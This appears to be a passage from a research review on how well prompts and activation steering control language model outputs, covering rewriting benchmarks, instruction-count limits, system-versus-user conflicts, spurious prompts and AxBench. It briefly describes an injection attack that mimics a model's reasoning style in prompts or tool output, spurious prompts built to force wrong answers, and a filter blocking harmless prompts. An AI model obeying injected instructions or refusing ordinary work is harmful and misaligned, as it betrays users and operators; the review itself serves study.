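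The formulas do not require more formal text to be harder to read, since difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences and formality depends on parts of speech. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. It replaced "i know x from high school" with a sentence about "an acquaintance from high school" and used longer words throughout, which made the post harder to read. After further training, the same model also used more formal words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the post became both more formal and easier to read.

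Changing a model's internal activations instead of its prompt also has side effects, which *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found to be common.

### "Slightly" and "much"

The prompts were vague about how much to change the text. They described a change of less than 0.2 as "slightly" and a change of more than 0.5 as "much", and used no adverb for anything in between. "More formal" could therefore mean that the user wanted a change of 0.25 or 0.45.

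Chang and colleagues therefore sorted the targets and the outputs into the same ranges before scoring them. If the target was 0.25 and the output moved by 0.45, both fall in the middle range and the model loses no points. This deals with vagueness within a range, but the model still has no information about where the ranges begin and end. On the length scale, 0.2 corresponds to about 286 words. If the prompt says "longer" and the model doubles a text of 100 words, most people would say it had complied, but the test counts the text as only slightly longer. Chang and colleagues accept that some miscalibration may arise because models use "slightly" and "much" differently from the way the test defines them.

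Vague adverbs explain the side effects less well, because a text becomes more formal even when the prompt asks only for a change in difficulty and forbids all others. More exact prompts, which gave Llama-3.1-8B the desired levels on a scale from 1 to 10, improved its scores only slightly.

Two later experiments also suggest that models respond weakly to degrees stated in the prompt. In a small test reported in *SENSESHIFT* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote positive and negative story endings, with and without the word "very" in the prompt. A standard sentiment program scored "negative" and "very negative" endings about the same, and even the endings that were supposed to be negative leaned positive. Adding "very" should have made some difference, whatever its exact meaning.

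*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared numbers in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", with a slider that adjusts an attribute's influence while the model writes. The slider produced a larger change per step on 29 of 35 dimensions, so the text responded more strongly to the requested level, though not necessarily more accurately.

### Better prompts, more attempts and further training

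Chang and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the error, all on Llama-3.1-8B. Some prompts listed concrete edits, such as joining short sentences or avoiding contractions. Others had the model propose its own edits before rewriting. The researchers tested each prompt that named the attributes to change both with and without the ban on other changes.

Listing edits and dropping the ban lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every prompt. The ban seems to involve a trade-off, because it is meant to prevent side effects but the model made less of the change the user wanted when the prompt included it.

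Another remedy is best-of-N sampling, which means generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest steering error. With four attempts, this small model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's on a single attempt. Its median orthogonality was 0.673, lower than Llama-3.3-70B's. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does.

Further attempts helped less. Doubling the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts can't have brought it below about 0.25. The method also needs a formula to pick the best attempt. Without one, an editor who wants a page that suits ten-year-olds would have to read all 128 versions.

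Reinforcement learning trains the model itself, rewarding rewrites with a low steering error. Chang and colleagues tested this on an easier task with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, where each request was to change just one. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts the model hadn't seen in training. These averages aren't comparable with the medians above.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
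|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error worked better than choosing the best of 128 attempts, but it did not reduce orthogonality. The paper's text reports an orthogonality of 0.121 after training, but its table lists that figure for the best-of-128 method. The table lists 0.160 for the trained model, slightly worse than before training.

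The low starting value is partly misleading, though, because a copy of the source text has no side effects. Before training, the model returned the source text word for word in 13% of cases, and its average miscalibration was about what it would have scored by changing nothing. After training, it stopped copying and made far more of the requested change, with about the same orthogonality.

The last two rows show why the reward has to cover both miscalibration and side effects. A model trained only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them, but its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than that of a model that never edits anything.

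Chang and colleagues also report that training largely separated difficulty from formality. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.330 for requests that moved the two in opposite directions and 0.216 for requests that moved them together, a gap of 0.114. The gap shrank to 0.005 after training, but mainly because the score for requests that moved them together worsened to 0.322. The score for requests that moved them in opposite directions improved only to 0.317.

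A model trained on formulas may also learn to satisfy the formulas instead of a reader. When asked to make a news story about a television judge much more informal, the trained model began, "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Formality fell to the bottom of the scale, but the sentences averaged 33 words instead of 23. This raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6, which counted in the test as a side effect on reading difficulty. Few readers would probably find the new version harder.

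To check the formulas, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B compare each original with its rewrite and pick which was longer, harder, more formal or more varied. It agreed with the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on both difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety. Guessing would agree about 50% of the time. The disagreements may be the small model's mistakes, but some of the measured error could also be differences that a reader wouldn't notice.

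### Targets that a model can certainly reach

Chang and colleagues assume that every target is attainable. Vafa and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a model's own output as the target. They split the shortfall between what a user ideally wants and what she gets into two parts:

total shortfall = producibility gap + steerability gap

The producibility gap is the difference between the ideal output and the best one the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between that best output and the one the user gets. When the target is something the model has already produced, the producibility gap is zero, so any remaining difference is the steerability gap.

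Neither gap alone is enough to judge a model. A model that could make only one picture would have no steerability gap but would be almost useless. Vafa and colleagues showed this trade-off by restricting the random starting points an image model could use. People then found it easier to reproduce the model's pictures, but the model became worse at matching pictures from other sources.

In their study of language models, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each rewrote news headlines in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to get the same model to turn the original into the rewrite. The study covered 118 target headlines and 62 participants.

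Other people then compared the results with the targets and said they would be very satisfied in only 18% of their ratings. In 47% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first, which is no better than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate at 59%, and the other four models ranged from 40% to 45%, each with a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

Participants could not use words from the target headline unless the original also contained them. This rule stopped them from dictating the target headline, but it also ruled out some natural ways of describing it, so people may do better in ordinary use. The rule applied to all five attempts, so it doesn't by itself explain why participants made no progress.

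In the image study, repeated prompting resembled best-of-N sampling more than learning. Twenty rewrites of a participant's first prompt, made without knowledge of the target, achieved 87% of the improvement people made in their own attempts. In a further experiment, the model offered variations of its picture and people picked the one they preferred instead of rewriting the prompt. Once reinforcement learning had tuned the variations, the last picture was closer to the target than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who rewrote prompts.

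### More recent tests

No one appears to have repeated Chang and colleagues' test on models released in 2026, but two papers from that year are relevant to its findings. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three mid-sized models could write text at five requested levels of a trait such as humour or clarity. GPT-4.1 compared the five outputs in pairs, and the researchers calculated how well the resulting order matched the requested one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

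When the prompt asked only for a level of humour in a story, the match score was 0.81 for Llama-11B, 0.95 for Gemma-12B and 0.92 for Qwen-14B. When it also set a random level of persuasiveness, the scores fell to 0.33, 0.74 and 0.88. Labroo and colleagues chose pairs of traits that ought to be independent, so this interference resembles the link between difficulty and formality, though it can be slight, as with Qwen. However, the score depends only on the order of the stories, so a model that made all five far too funny could still get a perfect 1.

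*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems that were fast and cheap but not the strongest available. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote passages of 300 or 600 words at five levels of difficulty. A passage counted as correct if the average of four readability formulas fell within a set band, such as grades 10 to 12.

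The passages were within about 12% of the requested length on average, after a second attempt when the first was too long or too short. But only 21% to 32% had the right difficulty. For all three models, passages were about two to three grades too easy at the two easiest levels and roughly nine to twelve grades too hard at the two hardest.

Because the errors were regular, Zhou and colleagues could correct them with a program. The program measures a passage and has the model replace words or restructure sentences. It accepts an edit only if the new version is closer to the band and keeps most of the names, numbers and key terms. With at most five rounds of editing, and fewer than two on average, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages reached the band.

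The comparison somewhat favors the program, because it started from existing passages while the plain prompts had to produce new ones. The program's high success rate is also partly circular, since it keeps editing until the text satisfies the formula that defines success, and no readers judged the results. A rewrite that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" would pass the content check. Zhou and colleagues did not measure formality, so the program may correct a text's difficulty but leave the side effects that Chang and colleagues found.

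## Many instructions, conflicting instructions and irrelevant wording

In their rewriting test, Chang and colleagues asked models to change three attributes of a text at a time. But a company that deploys a model may write dozens of rules into its system prompt, and users add their own requests, some of which contradict the rules. How reliably prompts work then depends on how many instructions a model can follow at once, whose instruction it follows when two conflict, and how much its answers change with wording that shouldn't matter.

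### Adding instructions until models drop some

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report. Each instruction is to include one exact word, so the researchers could go from 10 instructions to 500 without changing the kind of instruction. They took the words from American companies' annual filings and removed those too similar in meaning. A program searches each report for the exact words, so a report that contains only "accountable" fails the instruction to include "accountability".

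Twenty models from seven providers wrote five reports at each level. The table gives the share of required words that appeared in the reports of eight of these models.

| Model | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
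| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.6% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

As the list of instructions grew, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before they answer, included almost all the required words up to 150 or more, then declined quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily, while Llama 4 Scout soon omitted most of the words and then levelled off at a low rate of adherence. The tendency to neglect the end of the list more than the beginning was strongest at around 150 to 200 instructions. Near 500, models omitted words almost evenly across the list, so putting the important rules first helps less when the list is very long.

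These averages can make a model look more dependable than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed an average of 1.6 words when given 100 to include. If misses were independent, only about one report in five would contain every word. The researchers also reran a prompt when the model refused, listed the words without writing a report or wrote something incoherent, so a user who tries once may get worse results. With 500 required words, o3's reports in particular became less coherent. They were only about 1,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

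### Newer models and stricter scoring

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Three of the original models produced curves similar to the earlier ones. Newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. With up to 5,000 required words, GPT-5.5 included 99% of them, apart from one dip, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words when 5,000 were required. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half when 2,000 were required.

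The newer models also failed in new ways. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical. Claude's safety filter blocked some prompts because of the combinations of words in them, so Arize had to remove suspicious words and retry. The results come from a company's blog post and include only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. Arize warns that including words is only a proxy for following other kinds of instruction.

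A stricter test gives a very different impression. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt. They set the word count, paragraph count, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Eliav counted an essay as a success only if it met every rule.

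| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Much of the difference from Arize's figures comes from how results are counted. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, with independent errors, would write a perfect essay in fewer than 2% of attempts. Similarly, GPT-5.5's 99% at 5,000 words means each report is missing about 50 words.

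But Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five rules that every prompt shared, so small errors adding up can't be the whole explanation. The added rules must have made those five harder to follow. One likely reason is that the rules compete, since an essay with a word limit has little room for dozens of required words. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also found that tension between instructions increases with their number, even with ten or fewer, and explains an important part of the decline.

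Models also fail when given many instructions that cannot conflict. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it reached that accuracy with only half as many rules. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the experiment's design is more useful than its numbers.

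Repeating the instructions can help. Kutomanov describes an earlier test, MMMT-IF, in which instructions accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. When the researchers repeated all the instructions at the end, the share that models followed rose by 22 percentage points on average. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the instructions in a long conversation rather than carrying them out.

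### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Developers usually want the system prompt to prevail over a user who contradicts it. OpenAI's published rules for its models included this priority in 2024, and researchers call such an ordering an instruction hierarchy. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models followed it. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as answering in English versus French, or writing at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. The system prompt contained one constraint, and the user's message contained the task and the other constraint. Each constraint appeared in both positions, making 1,200 prompts, and a program checked which constraint each answer met.

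The table shows how often models from 2024 followed a constraint given on its own, and how often they followed the system prompt's constraint when the user contradicted it. In the last column, the system prompt also included an instruction to always follow this constraint.

| Model | Alone | In conflict | In conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
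| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

Some failed answers met neither constraint, for example by mixing the two languages, so a failure does not always mean that the model obeyed the user. When both constraints were in the user's message, all six models still favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20% of its answers.

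Five of the six models disobeyed the emphatic version of the prompt more often than not, even though it rules out exceptions. This largely answers the objection that a model is right to follow a user who asks for fewer than ten sentences, because the developer may have meant ten only as a default.

OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 Mini for this ability, using reinforcement learning on a set of conflicting instructions called IH-Challenge (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026). OpenAI reports that the model's score on conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, though the training may not have caused the drop. Even the score before training is far above GPT-4o's result in *Control Illusion*, but the tests differ and OpenAI was testing its own model.

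Independent tests suggest that progress is uneven. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that conflicted over format, vocabulary or style. Some models gave more weight to instructions in the system prompt, others favoured those from the user, and for the rest the position made no difference. Within the Gemma-4 family, larger models favoured the system prompt more strongly. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, as it had in Geng and colleagues' test.

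A model that follows the system prompt over the user may still obey instructions that appear elsewhere, such as in the web pages, files and program output that agents read. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that in *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of 37 model variants, strong obedience to system prompts over users did not predict resistance to conflicting instructions in a tool's output. It also describes an attack in which attackers write text in the style of the model's own reasoning and place it in a user's prompt or a tool's output. The attack worked 60% of the time against frontier models, which suggests that models judge where text comes from partly by its style.

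### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

Models can fail to respond to instructions, and they can also be affected by text that contains no relevant instruction. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such text. They call a system prompt spurious if it is written in ordinary language and neither mentions the task nor offers advice on solving it.

The language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidate system prompts for each task. The researchers told it to play with tone, ritual, persona or formatting and to avoid a list of forbidden words, which for mathematics included "number", "calculate" and "proof". A filter rejected any candidate that used a forbidden word. The target model then answered practice questions with each remaining candidate. The five candidates with the best scores served as examples for 24 new ones, and the researchers repeated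 this for three rounds. They used a second set of questions to choose the winner and reported its accuracy on a third. The search needs only the target model's answers, not access to its internal workings.

They tested four models from three families on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. For comparison, they used seven standard prompts, such as one telling the model to think step by step, and PromptWizard, a program that optimises a prompt for a particular benchmark. The table gives average accuracy.

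| Model | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Spurious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

For the two small models, the search found no prompt better than a good standard one. The gains for the two larger models were substantial, but the comparison favored the search because it could pick the best of many candidates for each benchmark.

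Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that produced a particular kind of answer whatever the question. They compared these prompts with one direct command for each behaviour, such as "Always pick the first answer". The first two rows below come from OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) and the other three from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Each figure is the share of answers that showed the target behaviour.

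| Target behaviour | OLMo-3-7B, command | OLMo-3-7B, spurious | Qwen3.5-27B, command | Qwen3.5-27B, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose option A | 24.4% | 73.7% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Choose a wrong answer | 86.6% | 46.4% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Give an even number | 77.9% | 72.6% | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Give a prime number | 16.9% | 14.8% | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Give a number below 10 | 40.5% | 35.2% | 78.0% | 18.3% |

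Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four models, the spurious prompt made models choose option A more often than the command did in 10 of 12 comparisons. But the paper's claim that commands are usually weaker does not hold for numbers, where the commands worked better in six of 12 comparisons, all with the two larger models. The spurious prompts may have had no effect on prime numbers. All four models gave primes between 14% and 15% of the time, but some correct answers are prime anyway, and the paper's comparison has no figure for an ordinary prompt.

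The "unrelated" prompts had nothing to do with the questions, but they did hint at the behaviour the researchers wanted. To get wrong answers, the researchers told the prompt writer to evoke misdirection, and to get option A, they had it write about being first. These hints make the result less mysterious, though it is still surprising that a hint could outperform a plain command, which got only 24% from OLMo-3-7B.

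### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Researchers knew well before this that small changes in a prompt could alter test scores. Eliav cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who changed only formatting such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and saw accuracy move by up to 76 percentage points on some models. If a model's knowledge really depended on such formatting, a single test score would be a poor measure of it.

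Hua and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, according to Batorski and colleagues' summary. Suppose a model chooses the same answers under two prompts and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under the first prompt it always answers with a letter, but under the second it writes out 16 of its correct answers in words. If the scoring program recognises only letters, the model's score drops from 80 to 64. Hua and colleagues also argue that some tests can exaggerate the effect of wording because they compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers instead of scoring what it writes.

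Something similar may explain part of the gains from spurious prompts. Qwen3.5-27B solved between 47% and 83% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems with the standard prompts and 92% with its spurious prompt. The standard prompts may have led it to write answers that were too long or not in the expected form, since a model that can reach 92% is unlikely to score 47% because of poor arithmetic. By contrast, every spurious prompt still told it to answer the question directly.

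In a further experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers generated prompts of meaningless characters, keeping only the few English words needed to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with gibberish, 54% with a readable spurious prompt and 41% with the best standard prompt. The story in the readable prompt therefore contributed nothing to accuracy on this test. The test was also small. The standard prompts' scores move in steps of 1.11 points, which implies about 90 questions, so the gain from 41% to 54% amounts to 12 more correct answers.

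Scoring cannot explain everything, because a model that picks option A in 99.9% of its answers has changed its choices and not merely their form. The meaning of the text mattered on GPQA, where Qwen3.5-27B almost always chose option A with the readable prompt but did so only 57% of the time with gibberish.

Replacing a rigid program with a language model as judge can introduce the opposite error, because a judge that accepts an answer in any form may also accept one that breaks a rule. Harada and colleagues, whose results Kutomanov reports, gave models ten instructions at once and measured the share of answers that followed all of them. The share was 66% according to the judge, but only 21% according to a program that checked each instruction.

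The criterion for success can also exaggerate sensitivity. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues, who presented each task in several versions, some reworded and some with a distracting addition. A model got credit only if it succeeded on all of them. Scores fell by as much as 62% compared with the usual test, and by 18% for GPT-5, the most robust model. But a model that failed 5% of the time by chance would score nearly 19% lower under this rule with five versions. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, a test also has to repeat the same wording several times.

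### A prompt that exists and a prompt that works

Two theoretical papers from 2023 seem to imply that some prompt can produce almost any behaviour. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of components, one of which shows the behaviour in question. Prompt text typical of that component increases its influence on what follows. Suppose the component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each added sentence is ten times as likely to come from it as from the rest of the model. After six sentences the odds are even, and after nine they are 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

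The proof assumes that the component starts with some weight, that its text is distinguishable from the rest, and that the model updates on the prompt in roughly this way. If the weight is zero, the proof does not show that such a prompt exists. The persona experiments only partly fit the theory, since additional sentences usually moved a model further but sometimes moved it back.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava and colleagues treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with inputs. Their theorem restricts which outputs a prompt can reach in a single attention head, one of the model components that combine information from different words. Their evidence that suitable prompts exist comes from experiments. They searched for short sequences of tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the real next token the model's most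 likely prediction. On models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they found a sequence of ten tokens or fewer in over 97% of cases.

Neither result shows that a plain instruction will work. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens, and the one that works may be gibberish nobody would think to write. Bhargava and colleagues searched for theirs by computer, and only had to control a single token after one particular passage. An editor needs to control a whole page, using words she can think of herself. Vafa and colleagues' participants also had difficulty finding the right words when they tried to recreate pictures that a model could certainly make.

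Searching for a spurious prompt doesn't always work either. After four sets of candidates, the best one Batorski and colleagues found got Qwen3.5-27B to give prime numbers in 15% of its answers, compared with 66% for the direct command, though a better spurious prompt may exist.

The results also leave open whether one prompt works on every model. Even if every model has a prompt that produces a given behaviour, the same prompt may not produce it in all of them. In Wolf and colleagues' argument, the necessary text depends on the model's components, and two models may differ in both the components and their weights.

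Batorski and colleagues tested transfer by giving prompts they had found for OLMo-3-7B to the two smallest models. In five of six comparisons, the transferred prompt scored 1 to 5 points below the spurious prompt found for that model on the same benchmark. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-0.8B on arithmetic, it scored 15 points lower. The small losses are weak evidence of transfer, because the scores had little room to fall. On medical exam questions, for instance, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored between 36% and 42% whatever the prompt.

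Moving a prompt to another kind of task lowered accuracy more. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of the arithmetic problems with the prompt found for them, but only 14% with the prompt found for the medical questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved almost none with the medical prompt. The medical test is multiple choice, so its prompt may have encouraged models to answer with a letter, while the arithmetic test needs a number. When the researchers searched on all seven benchmarks together, they found a single prompt for Qwen3.5-27B that averaged 73.3%, as good as using a separate prompt for each benchmark. They still had to run a new search for each model.

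The effects of ordinary layout choices also vary between models. When Eliav moved the same 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, with no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. With 80 rules, Gemini also followed 15 points fewer when they were in a table instead of plain text, and some of its replies contained fragments of its rule-checking and no essay. Using a table changed the share of rules the other four models followed by at most 2.5 points.

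## Prompting compared with changing a model's internal activations

Prompting changes only a model's input, but anyone with full access to the model can also change its internal activations while it generates text. Direct comparisons mostly favour prompting, at least on small models. The IBM researchers who built the persona benchmark had assumed in 2024, before those comparisons, that prompting was the weaker tool.

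### Adding a direction to the model's state

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a second list of numbers, known as a direction, to that state:

new state = old state + strength × direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. To steer a model towards baseball, a researcher takes its average activations on texts about baseball and subtracts its average activations on texts about other subjects. If the state had only two numbers, averaging (0.8, 0.3) for baseball and (0.2, 0.1) for everything else, the direction would be (0.6, 0.2). Adding it with a strength of 2 would change a state of (0.5, 0.5) to (1.7, 0.9), and the model should be more likely to mention baseball whatever the user asks. A negative strength pushes the model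 away from the subject.

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, applied steering with a negative strength to make Llama-2-7B less likely to agree with whatever the user believes. A user introduced herself as a researcher with a strong view and asked whether the model agreed with a related claim. Without steering, the model agreed. With steering, it no longer flattered her, but it also declined to give an opinion, replying that it had no personal opinions and that there was no global consensus.

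### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting, fine-tuning and internal methods on the same task. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept that might be unrelated to it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The study used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer and ten instructions per concept.

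For the prompting method, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. For the internal methods, they tried 14 strengths on half the instructions, picked the best one for each concept and scored it on the other half. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency:

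score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three marks is zero, the whole score is zero, as when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the question. The table averages the results for the two layers in each model.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.71 | 1.07 |
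| LoReFT | Activations, at several layers, after training | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | Activations, along one direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Researchers had hoped to steer models with these features, so the method's low score attracted the most attention.

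The size of prompting's lead over internal methods depends partly on whether LoReFT counts as one of them. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, which makes ReFT-r1 the best internal method. But LoReFT changes activations without changing the model's weights, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) class it as activation steering in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. If LoReFT is counted as an internal method, then an internal method equalled prompting on the smaller model and fell well behind only on the larger one. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, probably because that model follows instructions better.

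The autoencoder may also have done badly because its features had poor labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) labelled features of the 9B model with the tags that Stack Exchange users gave their own posts, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the eleven forums they used, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, which also did better on these simpler concepts than it had in AxBench.

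Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow prompts. This training may explain why prompting works better, but someone who only wants the result still has no reason to choose another method. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Eleven side effects

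AxBench's score covers relevance and fluency, but a steered model might also get worse at arithmetic or start refusing harmless requests. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 23 methods on the same two models and measured eleven side effects. These were changes in relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They divided each change by the range of its scale and averaged the results, so 0.10 means the model got worse by a tenth of the scale on average.

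One newer internal method, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's own score. It acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token. Its training uses the same written prompts, so it also depends on prompting. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for 50 concepts in English. A language model wrote the "tailored" prompt for each concept. The "fixed" prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

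| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 2B, fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 9B, tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 9B, fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |

A-PSR outperformed the tailored prompt because its answers included more of the concept, but they also strayed further from the question. It also needed many training examples. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it gained less than the tailored prompt on both the 2B model (0.63 versus 0.79) and the 9B model (0.91 versus 1.06).

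Yang and colleagues then looked for a method that expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt and had fewer side effects. They call a setting undominated if no other tested setting is better on both measures. For example, if the prompt had an average side effect of 0.03, and A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly but had an average side effect of 0.12, neither would dominate the other. A method with stronger expression than the prompt and an average side effect of 0.02 would dominate the prompt.

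With the eleven side effects weighted equally, no internal method dominated the prompt on either model at any strength tested. Someone building a mathematics tutor, however, would care more about arithmetic than about most of the other measures, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained undominated in 99.83% of those sets on the 2B model and 99.92% on the 9B.

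The figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1% when the weights drawn were concentrated on a few measures. Another method may do better on one or two particular side effects, so a developer who worries about only those should test for them directly.

Being undominated is also weaker than being best. A-PSR could be undominated too, and a user who wants as much of the concept as possible might reasonably prefer it. The random weights show only that the result doesn't depend on weighting the eleven measures equally, but it could still change with other models or measures.

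Prompting also remained effective for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, where the tailored prompt kept 100% of its English gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B. A-PSR kept 92% and 96%, but ReFT-r1 kept only 66% and 61%. With most internal methods, responses expressed the concept about as much as in English but lost more relevance and fluency.

### How internal steering goes wrong

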